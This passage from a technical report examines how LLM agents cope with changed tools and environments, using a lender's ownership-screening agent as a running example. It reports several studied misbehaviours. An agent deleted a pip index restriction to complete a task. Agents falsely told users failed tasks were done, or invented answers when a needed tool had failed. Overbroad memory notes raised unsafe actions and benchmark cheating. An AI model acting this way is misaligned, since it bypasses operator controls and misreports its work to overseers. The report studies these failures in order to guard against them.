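| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
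| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse after the change on all three sets, with average adaptation gaps of 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 points. A high score in the normal environment did not reliably predict a small gap. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini started slightly ahead of Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash but ended about 12 points behind them. An operator who chose among those three by their ordinary scores would have picked the one that scored lowest after the change. Ordinary scores did identify the weakest models on Endless Terminals, where the three that scored lowest before the change also scored lowest after it.

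The amount of reasoning a model does before each action also affects how well it adapts. Raising GPT-5.4-mini from low to high reasoning effort lifted its success in altered environments from 41.5% to 61.9% and cut its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6, however, did worse at high effort (70.8%) than at medium (74.7%). An operator should therefore test the agent with the settings it will use in production, since it may adapt much less well at a lower-effort setting.

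### Noticing a change and acting on it

On Endless Terminals, telling the agents about the change recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. Singh and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs and found that agents often noticed the change but failed to deal with it, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that agents mostly fail because they don't notice changes.

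GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was unexpected in almost the same share of runs (80.6% and 80.0%), but GPT-5.5 identified the cause more often (78.5% of runs, compared with 55.3%) and revised its strategy more often (77.5%, compared with 47.1%). Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

A revised strategy is counted only if it gets past the obstacle, so a low figure for revised strategies is partly another measure of failure. The fall from 80.0% to 55.3% between recognition and diagnosis is better evidence of where Grok-4.20 goes wrong. Diagnosis also seems to help later on. Grok-4.20 completed 64% of tasks when it revised its strategy after finding the cause, compared with 20% when it revised without finding the cause. But the easier tasks may have had more obvious causes, so this doesn't prove that diagnosis made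 the difference.

In one test, GPT-5.5, a strong model, failed to count the lines in some log files that contained words such as ERROR. The altered environment stored the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search found nothing and gave no error message. GPT-5.5 found the zeros suspicious, but it searched again in the same way and reported that the words were absent. In another run, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini looked at the raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the right counts. The lender's agent would make GPT-5.5's mistake if it accepted an empty search result from an overloaded register as "no match".

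This is probably a general weakness. In *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), Kraishan injected various faults into tools and found that agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. A test set made up only of outages and error messages would therefore make an agent look more reliable than it is. The lender should include some changes that produce plausible wrong values, such as last month's shareholders or two owners with their stakes swapped.

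### Changing tools, requests and responses

Testers can also choose the type of change in advance instead of deriving it from the agent's runs. This is easier and suits an operator who already knows what is likely to change.

Many of these tests change the interface a model uses to call its tools. *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced an early example, ToolQA-D, in which GPT-4 randomly changed the tools' names, parameters and response formats. The old answer key still worked because the grader checked only the final result. A grader that required a fixed sequence of calls would have marked solutions adapted to the new interface as wrong.

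In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) first renamed the 13 tools in a simulated household and then merged them into 5. The agent still had to do tasks such as putting a plate on the coffee table, but any call in the old format returned "Invalid tool format". Some agents whose harness had given them little guidance during training did well with the original tools but far worse after the merger.

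It is hard to know how closely such changes resemble real ones. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) combines renamed and reordered parameters, altered tool descriptions and irrelevant extra tools, all invented rather than taken from the change records of real interfaces. The lender could build a more realistic test by recreating each change in two years of the register's release notes.

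Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, made larger changes with a system called ProEvolve. The system took a simulated online shop with 51 tools and generated successive versions that added functions, then added shortcuts, and then removed some tools. When tools were removed, four of the five models completed fewer stages of their tasks than in the original shop. GPT-5's completion rate fell from 56% to 45%, while its average number of tool calls rose from 8.1 to 20.6 because it kept retrying tools that no longer existed. An operator who pays for each call would notice the extra cost even without checking the results.

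ProEvolve writes new tasks for each version of the shop, so these differences aren't adaptation gaps. For example, GPT-5's rate rose to 77% in the version with shortcuts. The shortcuts may have helped, but the new tasks may also have been easier.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of changing the user's request, the tools and the tools' responses in a setting they call OpenAgent. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate example runs and another by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The agents had to look up phone numbers, locations and ticket prices, and the test set contained 880 questions.

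The two copies had different weaknesses. Padding the questions with irrelevant detail cut the reinforcement-learning copy's accuracy from 91% to 61%, but the imitation copy's only from 82% to 75%. Inserting "1_" into the name of one price tool cut the imitation copy's accuracy from 82% to 67% and left the other copy's at 91%. The imitation copy lost half its accuracy when a tool kept its name but its new description ruled out the old use, and 45% when a tool's response announced that the tool was obsolete and named a replacement. A single robustness score would have hidden these differences, so an operator should report results separately for each type of change.

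Lv and colleagues also included questions that the agent could not answer because a necessary tool had failed, with no substitute. The correct response was to say so, which the original model did in 12.2% of cases and the fully trained imitation copy in 0.2%. Otherwise, they mostly invented answers or kept trying. This was one small model from 2024, and larger models may do much better. But AGNI discards unsolvable tasks, so even a perfect AGNI score would not show that an agent will stop when it cannot complete a task. For the lender, an agent that invents an ownership chain while the register is offline is worse than one that leaves the alert for a human.

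### Changes while the agent is working

In all of these tests except some in OpenAgent, the change is in place before the agent starts. Changes can also happen during a task. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested this with a grid puzzle. The agent sees only the nearest squares, and has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. Some squares follow hidden rules. For example, one type yields a fragment half the time if the agent has plenty of energy, but may become a hazard if the agent has little. The environment changes every 25 steps, which can make movement less reliable or use more energy. Every 50 steps the agent jumps to another square, and at step 100 its own actions become less reliable.

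On the smallest grid, the success rates of the four leading models ranged from 34% for GPT-5 mini to 50% for Gemini 3 Pro. On the largest, they ranged from 26% for GPT-5.2 to 38% for Gemini 3 Pro. The puzzle is hard, but the main results include no runs without the changes, so they can't show how much of the difficulty the changes cause. The models' successful runs averaged between 23 and 85 steps, depending on the model and grid. Many of these runs probably ended before step 100, so they provide little evidence of how agents cope when their own abilities change.

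In Gaia2, a benchmark by Froger and colleagues, time keeps passing while the agent thinks, so a message can arrive while it is still deciding what to do about the previous one. In one task, the agent must arrange a property viewing with a friend and update the calendar if she replies with a different time or property. According to *ARE*, time in VendingBench, an earlier simulation, advances only when the agent acts, and new events arrive in a batch each simulated morning.

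GPT-5 at high reasoning effort completed 69.2% of the tasks that mainly required a long series of actions, but only 40.4% of those that required adapting to events. The two groups contain different tasks, so the 29-point difference isn't an adaptation gap either. The viewing example is easier to handle than many real changes in one respect, because the instruction includes a warning that the friend may reply.

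Gaia2 does include one comparison on the same tasks, which have deadlines, such as ordering a cab if nobody answers within three minutes. GPT-5 at high effort completed none of them in the normal setting and 34.4% when its thinking took no simulated time. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 8.1% and 26.7%. Tests that stop the clock while an agent thinks therefore don't show when long reasoning makes it miss a deadline. At the lender, an agent that spends an hour on a complicated ownership chain might clear a company after checking its owners against a watchlist that has since changed.

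### Reading a result

Suppose the lender's agent found 24 of the 30 flags with the normal register and wrongly flagged 4 companies, giving 90 correct answers. With fractions, it flags nobody, so it gets the 24 alerts it had correctly flagged wrong and the 4 it had wrongly flagged right. These 28 alerts account for the whole 20-point gap.

If *b* alerts out of *n* go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, the standard error of the gap is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*. Here that is √24 / 100, or 4.9 points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the true gap is probably between 10 and 30 points. With 20 alerts in the same proportions, the margin would be about 21 points, and the lender couldn't rule out that the change had no effect.

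Repeated runs matter because the same agent can act differently on the same task. In one AGNI task, the agent had to build a login service, and an altered setting stopped the finished program from starting. In one run, GPT-5.5 launched the program, read the error message, fixed the problem and passed all ten tests. In another, it only checked that the program file existed, and its program failed all ten tests.

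Five runs on one task give the operator less information than one run on each of five tasks. If the 700 runs behind GPT-5.5's 74.5% on the altered Endless Terminals tasks were independent, the 95% margin would be about 3 points. If all five runs on a task always had the same result, it would be about 7 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between, but the published table gives no margins. Kimi-2.6 at 74.7%, GPT-5.5 at 74.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 74.2% are therefore effectively tied, while GPT-5.4-mini, at 61.9%, is probably worse. The margins in Gaia2, such as 40.4 ± 2.2, also understate the uncertainty. They appear to be single standard errors, which are about half the width of a 95% margin, and to treat three runs of the same task as independent.

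A small gap may reflect a low base score, because an agent can't lose successes it never had. An agent that fails every task in both environments has a gap of zero. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost two thirds of its successes and GPT-5.4-mini lost 39%, but Mistral-Large-3 had the smaller gap, about 14 points compared with 29, because its base score was only 21.1%. Base scores also affect comparisons of how harmful the changes to each benchmark were. The average gap was 16.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2 and 30.7 on Endless Terminals, but the losses were closer as a share of the base score, at 29% and 37%.

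An assessor should therefore ask for the success rates before and after the change, as well as the gap between them, and check the units. Singh and colleagues give losses in percentage points, while Lv and colleagues often give them as a share of the original accuracy. For example, the imitation copy's fall from 82% to 41% is a loss of 41 percentage points, or 50% of its original accuracy.

The mix of cases in a test set can completely hide a failure. Only a few of the lender's real alerts call for a flag. Suppose a realistic sample of 100 contains 5 that do, and the agent normally finds 4 of them and correctly clears 91 of the other 95, for a total of 95 correct answers. After the switch to fractions, it clears everybody and misses every flag, but it still gets 95 answers right, so the adaptation gap is zero. The lender's test set therefore contains 30 cases that call for a flag, and the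 lender should calculate separate gaps for missed flags and false positives.

An agent can also succeed in an unacceptable way. One AGNI task required the agent to repair pip, a program that installs software packages. The altered environment contained a setting that stopped pip from looking up packages in its usual index, and in the successful run the agent deleted that setting. Such a setting may be there on purpose, like a locked folder, for example to keep out unapproved software. Singh and colleagues accept that an agent can complete a task by breaking operational rules, and want evaluations to examine behaviour as well as results. The lender could include access controls among its changes and fail any run in which the agent gets around them.

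### From single changes to months of use

All of the published scores come from models that are or soon will be out of date. Gaia2's scores cover models from 2025, and the newest model version in the AGNI evaluation dates from July 2026. Froger and colleagues expected models to solve their benchmark eventually. An operator should reuse the designs of these tests but measure its own agent, and do so again when the model changes.

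Even an up-to-date test score covers only a small part of what happens in months of use. Singh and colleagues caution that their results don't show that agents adapt reliably to several changes at once, in very long tasks or in open-ended deployment. Each of their runs included one deliberate change and lasted at most 32 turns.

Several changes together can do more damage than you would expect from testing them separately. If each of three changes cut success by a tenth and their effects were independent, 73% of the original success rate would remain (0.9³). But if the agent handles fractions by comparing the register with the company's own filings, and the filings become unavailable, it loses both a source and its way of handling fractions. A list of 20 possible changes contains 190 pairs, so the lender can test only a few likely ones. Outage drills, in which staff deliberately switch off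 parts of the working system, can reveal some combinations that nobody thought to simulate.

A gap measured on curated changes doesn't predict average performance, because AGNI selects changes that break the agent's usual approach, and most changes in a real environment don't. If the register's format changed once a year and engineers took two working days out of 250 to fix the agent, a 20-point gap would lower the yearly average by only 0.16 points. The entire drop would occur on those two days, when the agent would handle about 600 alerts.

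Short tests also don't show whether an agent learns from a change. Each AGNI run starts from scratch, so a 75% success rate means the agent finds a way around the change in three runs out of four. If the lender's agent also kept no memory between alerts, it would have to rediscover the fractions 300 times a day, and would fail on about 75 alerts a day until somebody intervened.

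## Preparing the agent to adapt: training, memory and retrieval

The lender can record the register's switch to fractions where its agent will use it, so the agent doesn't have to rediscover the change on every alert. The lender can put this information in the agent's instructions, the documents it retrieves, its stored memory, the code of its tools or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The times in the table are rough estimates for a business like the lender.

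| Place | Time to change | What it can express | How to undo a change | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Minutes | Short rules and facts | Restore the old text | The agent overlooks a line far from the request |
| Retrieved documents | Minutes, once the new text exists | Large bodies of facts, such as a watchlist | Restore the old document | The agent doesn't look, or the document lacks the answer |
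| Stored memory | Seconds, while the agent works | Whatever the agent notes about its own experience | Delete the note, though later notes may repeat it | An outdated or overgeneral lesson |
| Tool code | Hours to days | Exact calculations and checks | Restore the old version | An input that the programmer didn't expect |
| Model weights | Days to weeks | Skills and habits that are hard to put into words | Reload the old weights | The model loses old skills |

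The tool code should probably convert the fractions. An engineer adds a line that multiplies every holding by 100, and the agent never has to deal with the change. A line in the instructions is quicker to write, but the agent then has to apply it correctly on every alert. Retraining a model to remember one register's format would be slow and wasteful. Training is better suited to general habits, such as investigating a number that looks odd, and those habits can help with changes that nobody has identified yet.

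### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues tried to train such habits into Qwen3-8B, a small model with about 8 billion weights. They mainly used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above their average. They split 8,000 terminal tasks in half and used AGNI to build an altered version of each task in the first half.

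This produced three training sets of equal size. The ordinary set contained all 8,000 original tasks. The unpaired set combined the altered first half with the original second half, and the paired set contained the first half in both its original and altered versions. The table gives success rates on 140 pairs of new test tasks. The last column is the success rate in altered environments divided by the success rate in the original ones.

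| Training | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Gap (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 | 20% |
| Ordinary set, GRPO | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 | 20% |
| Ordinary set, ECHO | 68.7 | 26.3 | 42.4 | 38% |
| Unpaired set, GRPO | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 49% |
| Paired set, GRPO | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 49% |
| Paired set, GRPO, action labels | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary GRPO training raised success in altered environments from 7.1% to 11.1%, but it widened the adaptation gap from 29.2 to 45.8 points. Both before and after this training, the model kept about a fifth of its success when the environment changed, so it had improved at the tasks but not at coping with changes. When half the training tasks had altered environments, it kept about half of its success. The difference between the unpaired and paired sets is too small to mean much on 140 test pairs.

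ECHO, another reinforcement-learning method, reached 26.3% in altered environments after training only on ordinary tasks. The choice of training method may therefore matter about as much as training in altered environments.

The action labels came from an analysis of stronger models, which were better at diagnosing surprises and making new plans. Qwen3-8B had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this request to the instructions of the model already trained on the paired set, without retraining it, raised its success rate in altered environments from 29.5% to 32.6%. A new copy trained with the labels from the start reached 37.9%.

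Singh and colleagues also tried three schemes that gave extra rewards based on these labels. Two of them barely raised success, to 38.0% and 38.8%. The third, "Diagnosed Exploration", cut it to 25.1% and lowered success in the original environments to 53.9%. One possible reason is that the model supplies its own labels, so it can write "diagnose" without diagnosing anything.

The gains carried over only weakly to TB-Lite, a harder set of tasks, where success in altered environments rose from 2.7% with ordinary GRPO training to 5.0% with the paired set. In the main test, even the best version of Qwen3-8B solved fewer than 40% of the altered tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 74.5% without any of this training. An operator with a small model would probably gain more by switching to a stronger model than by training the small one this way.

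### Training with faults and noise

Operators can also train an agent on faults they choose. Lv and colleagues did this for the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned by imitating example runs. In their perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, perturbed examples make up 30% of the training data. Some contain an unexpected response, such as a notice that a tool is obsolete, followed by the right correction. Others contain a fatal error, after which the agent stops and says so. In a third group, the tools have new names and reworded descriptions.

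The first three result columns show how much of its original accuracy the agent lost when a familiar tool's description ruled out its old use, when a response redirected the agent to another tool, and when two tools had to run in reverse order. The last column shows how often the agent said that an impossible task was impossible.

| Disturbed examples | Old use ruled out | Redirected | Reversed order | Admits failure |
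|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 45.3% | 28.0% | 0.2% |
| Unexpected responses only | 30.1% | 3.2% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | 38.9% | 36.5% | 31.7% | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools only | 14.9% | 34.2% | 10.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 4.1% | 5.3% | 9.8% | 99.6% |

Each kind of example mostly fixed the weakness it resembled. Practice with unexpected responses taught the agent almost nothing about when to stop, so an operator shouldn't expect training on one kind of fault to prepare an agent for the rest. The reversed tools are a partial exception, because renaming helped there even though it didn't change the order of any steps. Raising the share of disturbed examples to 40% or lowering it to 20% made all four results slightly worse.

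Too much disturbance during training can do harm. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained Qwen3-8B with simulated users who were vague or changed their minds, and tools that returned errors, cut-off results or false information. The model made 64 attempts at each task, at most half of them with this noise. The noise became more frequent and more severe only once the model's success rate with noise was within 5 points of its rate without it.

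On noisy food-delivery tasks, this model succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% after the same training without noise. On clean tasks, the rates were 22.3% and 21.3%. When every training attempt contained noise, success rates fell to 13.3% on noisy tasks and 14.8% on clean ones, both lower than after training without noise.

Random noise also differs from a lasting change. If the register times out once, the agent should try again, but after the switch to fractions, a second query returns the same fraction. An agent that has practised only with temporary faults may learn to retry when it should look for the cause.

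### Training with the right harness

The harness an agent is trained with affects how well it copes with new tools later. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on household tasks with three harnesses. The sparse one gave each tool a one-line description. The middle one also listed the tools available at each moment. The rich one added full descriptions of how the tools work together and a reminder of what the agent was carrying. They then tested the agents on the merged tools, with the descriptions updated to match.

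With the rich harness, success fell from 86.9% to 69.6% after the merger. With the middle and sparse harnesses, it fell by 45.2 and 47.8 points, and 75% to 81% of the agents' calls had an invalid format. These agents were trained with GiGPO, a refinement of GRPO that also scores individual steps. Training with plain GRPO and the sparse harness made the model less adaptable. It succeeded only 2.7% of the time after the merger, compared with 13.5% for the untrained model.

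Adding a better harness only after training recovered little of the benefit of training with it. The GRPO model scored 20.7 points higher when it trained with the middle harness than when it received that harness only at test time. With the rich harness, the difference was 22.5 points. A smaller model recovered part of this kind of loss by training a little longer with the new harness. An operator who plans to retrain a model should therefore choose the harness first. This evidence is limited because the simulator itself supplied the list of usable tools, and few real systems can supply one that is always correct.

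### Losing old skills

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on a new task damages a model's older abilities. For example, a lender that retrains its model on files from a new register might find that the model has become worse at handling long ownership chains.

The training method affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small model on maths, chemistry or tool use and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, its scores on those benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, reached similar scores on the new task only when the model lost old skills. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in the Llama and Qwen model families in *Retaining by Doing*. In the experiments of *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning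 was slower to learn the new task.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how far the retrained model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original model gives answer *y* with probability π₀(y) and the retrained model with probability π(y), the divergence is the sum of π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y)) over all answers, averaged over the new task's inputs. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models.

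Suppose the lender's original model, when given a fraction, multiplies it by 100 in 60% of cases, compares it with 0.25 in 10% and makes a mistake in 30%. Two retrained versions each make a mistake in only 1% of cases. Version A multiplies in 85% and compares in 14%, while version B multiplies in 1% and compares in 98%. A's divergence is 0.78 and B's is 3.25 (using natural logarithms), so B has probably forgotten more, although both are equally accurate on fractions.

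Reinforcement learning tends to produce something like A, because it reinforces correct answers that the model already gives. Imitation produces B if the engineer who wrote the examples happened to prefer comparing with 0.25. The operator can calculate the divergence without testing old skills, which is useful because nobody can list all the skills a language model has. Replay, which means mixing older training data into the new set, is a simple precaution. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using replay with both a model's published training data and new examples that the original model generated.

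### Outdated memories

Memory can make an agent perform worse than one with no experience. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Agents based on six models completed a task on one version, then a similar task on either the same version or the other one. The services accepted outdated requests without returning an error. For example, after the calendar's "attendees" field became "guests", an agent that still wrote "attendees" created an event with no participants.

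In one set of tests, the documentation did not explain what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 was the highest. Agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time, agents with valid experience 100%, and agents with outdated experience 23%. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in at least 88% of tasks, but agents with outdated experience succeeded in at most 49%. Experienced agents rarely consulted the documentation before acting. In 347 of their 348 failures with complete documentation, they told the user that the task was done.

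In a version of the test where agents needed information from earlier tasks, outdated experience did more harm as it accumulated, with the success rate falling from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. The harm was smaller when agents used memory files, retrieved notes or saved scripts instead of a full conversation history, but outdated experience still lowered the success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points.

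Putting the right information in the agent's instructions was not enough. Telling agents that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to check the documentation lowered success to 29% when it was in the system prompt (the standing text at the start of a session), but raised it to 99% when it was next to the request. When the documentation lacked the answer, the instruction next to the request brought success only to 25%. Telling agents to read back and correct what they had stored brought it to 69% in that case, but took about three times as many model calls as a run with valid experience.

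The lender should therefore attach the register's current documentation to each alert. The lender's agent mostly reads data, so it has no stored result to check. The harness can still test whether a company's direct holdings add up to about 100.

Memory can also help agents stop using old methods. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where some commands stop working during the test, memory cut the number of obsolete calls per task from 3.67 to 2.05 for Qwen 3.6 27B but raised it from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Memory may help more in this test than in Xu and colleagues' because a failed command gives the agent something to record, while their services gave no sign of trouble.

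### Wrong lessons

A memory can also be wrong from the start. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) examined 24 summaries that agents wrote after reaching a dead end in a visual puzzle. In all 24, the agent blamed a slip or missing information, such as a click that hadn't registered, and failed to recognize that it had used up the free holes. Most retries ended in exactly the same dead end.

Agents often turn a single request into a general rule. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), simulated users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents wrote notes about these requests, and 93% of the notes gave broader permission than the user had given. In later high-stakes simulations, such as a large payment to an unverified account, these notes raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to between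 66% and 81%. Using raw transcripts of the same conversations instead of notes usually did less harm but didn't remove the problem.

The lender could easily create such a note. A reviewer who has just checked a certain family trust might tell the agent not to send it to her again, and the agent might then stop flagging any family trusts.

Rewriting notes causes further damage. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it could already solve without memory. The model revised its notes after each puzzle, and after ten rounds it solved only about 53% of them. Notes it wrote in one pass over all the puzzles did no harm. Stronger models that managed their own memory improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5's rose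 from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still better than with no memory.

Keeping the original records seems safer than keeping only the conclusions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 43.2% when it kept rewriting its lessons and 76.6% when it kept the raw records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested three smaller models on three benchmarks. Average success across the nine combinations was 41% for a standard agent without memory, 49% with stored rules and 54% with stored records. It was 60% when the agent kept the records, wrote guidance for the current task if that seemed useful, and then discarded it. A bad rule can still affect later tasks in this design, because the actions it influenced remain in the records, but the agent no longer reads the rule itself.

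Some lessons are correct only for a while. If the register goes offline for two weeks, the agent might note that it should look up owners in scanned documents and keep doing so after the register returns. An expiry date on the note may not be enough, since Xu and colleagues found that version labels in memory files helped only a little, so the harness itself should delete the note when it expires. Retraining on two weeks of scans would be worse, because nobody can delete a single learned behavior from a model's weights.

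### Agents that modify themselves

A self-updating agent can alter its model, memory, tools and workflow, according to *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). Such changes can improve results. *Harness-R1* (2026) trained a model to edit other agents' harnesses after studying their failures. Its edits improved results in 56 of 63 combinations of agent and benchmark, left four unchanged and made three worse, by at most 2 points. The average gain was 7 points for 20 agents that were not used in the model's training.

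These gains were measured on benchmarks, and an agent can adapt to a benchmark's peculiarities. *TransHarness* (2026) warns that feedback from a fixed set of tasks makes such overfitting hard to distinguish from real improvement, and that gains are hard to sustain on other kinds of task. The problem is worse if the agent also controls the tests. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a misleading signal can then affect all of the agent's later behaviour, not just one result.

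Liang and colleagues, for example, had agents repair software tests that really were out of date, and the agents noted that they should update tests that failed. On a benchmark where the only way to pass is to cheat, these notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Claude Fable 5's.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) studies agents that store their highly rated work and reuse it in similar cases. A screening agent that learned this way would be misled by its ratings even if nobody cheated. The lender's reviewers see only flagged cases, so they can mark the agent down for false alarms but not for cases it missed, and it would learn to flag less.

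### Frozen or self-updating

A frozen agent changes only when people change it. An assessor who tested it in March knows what is running in June, and one misunderstood conversation can't alter its later decisions. But when its environment changes, it keeps failing until somebody notices and fixes it. A self-updating agent can respond within minutes and handle small changes that no engineer would have time for.

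Whether to let an agent update itself depends heavily on how soon somebody would notice a bad update. Suppose a tool change causes the lender's frozen agent to make 60 errors a day for the two days that engineers need to fix it, for a total of 120. A self-updating agent solves the problem at once but sometimes stores a wrong lesson that causes 3 errors a day. If somebody notices within 5 days, the wrong lesson causes at most 15 errors, so self-updating is better even if every update goes wrong. If only a yearly audit would reveal it, the lesson could last 250 working days and cause 750 errors. Self-updating would then be better only if fewer than 16% of updates went wrong.

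That target may be hard to meet because many of the notes in Liang and colleagues' study were too broad, although a broad note doesn't always lead to an error. The calculation also assumes that engineers never make a bad update themselves.

Self-updating agents therefore suit work with frequent changes, fast and trustworthy feedback, and actions that are easy to reverse, such as writing code that must pass tests the agent can't edit. A frozen agent suits work like the lender's screening, where errors stay hidden or do lasting harm and changes are rare enough for people to keep up.

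A frozen agent can still adapt while handling a single alert if it discards its conclusions afterwards. It can also propose lasting changes for people to consider. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) suggests testing a proposed lesson on the kind of case that prompted it, on borderline cases where it might not apply, and on older cases. If the agent proposed to stop flagging family trusts, the lender could test the rule on past alerts in which a watchlisted person had hidden behind one.

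## Detecting drift while the agent is running

A frozen agent keeps failing after a change until somebody notices, so the damage depends largely on how long that takes. The operator can monitor the agent's inputs, steps and outputs, as well as the eventual outcomes. The first three are available immediately for every alert, but only the outcomes show whether the agent was right, and they can arrive months late or never.

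| Level | What the lender can record | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Length of ownership chains, countries, missing fields | At once | A new correct answer for the same file |
| Steps | Tools called, length of runs, retries | At once | A wrong answer reached in the usual way |
| Outputs | Share of alerts flagged | At once | Errors that cancel out in the total |
| Outcomes | Audit results, findings by supervisors | Days to years | Whatever nobody checks |

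For example, if the agent is still reading last month's watchlist, a newly added name can get past the first three levels because the files, the agent's steps and the share of flagged alerts all look normal. Practitioners on a panel covered in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) highlighted this general kind of silent failure.

Stable outputs can also hide a change in how the agent decides. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of a credit agent that keeps approving 73% of applications but for different reasons, which someone could learn to exploit. The paper proposes tracking the agent's written reasoning as well. A large, lasting shift in that reasoning would justify a review, although it may not reflect how the agent reached its decisions.

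### Measuring drift in the inputs

Banks have monitored the inputs of their credit models for years, usually with the population stability index. The operator sorts cases into bins and compares each bin's current share, *a*, with its expected share, *e*:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

Suppose the lender sorts files into four bins by the number of links in the ownership chain. During testing, each bin held a quarter of the files, but the shares are now 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

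| Links in the chain | Expected | Current | (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Two | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Three | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Four or more | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that this rule ignores the number of cases and the number of bins, although both affect the values that chance alone can produce.

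If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of files roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. With four equal bins and 300 files a day, the index exceeds 0.026 by chance on only one day in 20. That threshold rises to 0.10 with 20 bins and 300 files, and to 0.26 with four bins and 30 files. The lender's 0.228 is therefore almost certainly a real change if it comes from a full day's 300 files, but might be noise if it comes from 30.

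Very large samples cause the opposite problem. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test finds this highly significant (a p-value of 0.15%), but few practitioners would care. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest also reporting the overlap between the two distributions, which is calculated by taking the smaller of the two shares in each bin and adding them up. In the lender's case it is 10 + 20 + 25 + 25 = 80%, which is easier to explain to a manager than an index of 0.228. The overlap also works when a bin was empty during testing, whereas the index becomes infinite.

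Input drift can lower the error rate as well as raise it. Suppose the agent gets 1% of one-link and two-link files wrong, 2% of three-link files and 4% of longer ones. The drift would then raise its overall error rate from 2% to 2.5%. If the shares had instead moved to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index would still be 0.228, but the error rate would fall to 1.5%.

Results can also get worse while the index stays low. When layered files rose from 5% to 11% of the lender's alerts in the earlier example, wrong results rose from about 19 to 23 a day, but the index was only 0.05. Sometimes only the measurement has changed. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new credit provider looks up everybody in the market. Every customer then has one more credit enquiry on file and appears riskier, although their actual risk hasn't changed.

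### Detecting a rise in errors

To detect errors directly, the lender needs labels, meaning checked answers. It can feed them into a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, a method from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. A running total *S* starts at zero, and after each checked case it becomes

*S* = max(0, *S* + *x* − *k*)

where *x* is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The lender wants to know if the error rate rises from 2% to 5%, so it sets *k* halfway between them, at 0.035. Each error then adds 0.965 to *S*, and each correct answer subtracts 0.035, though *S* never falls below zero.

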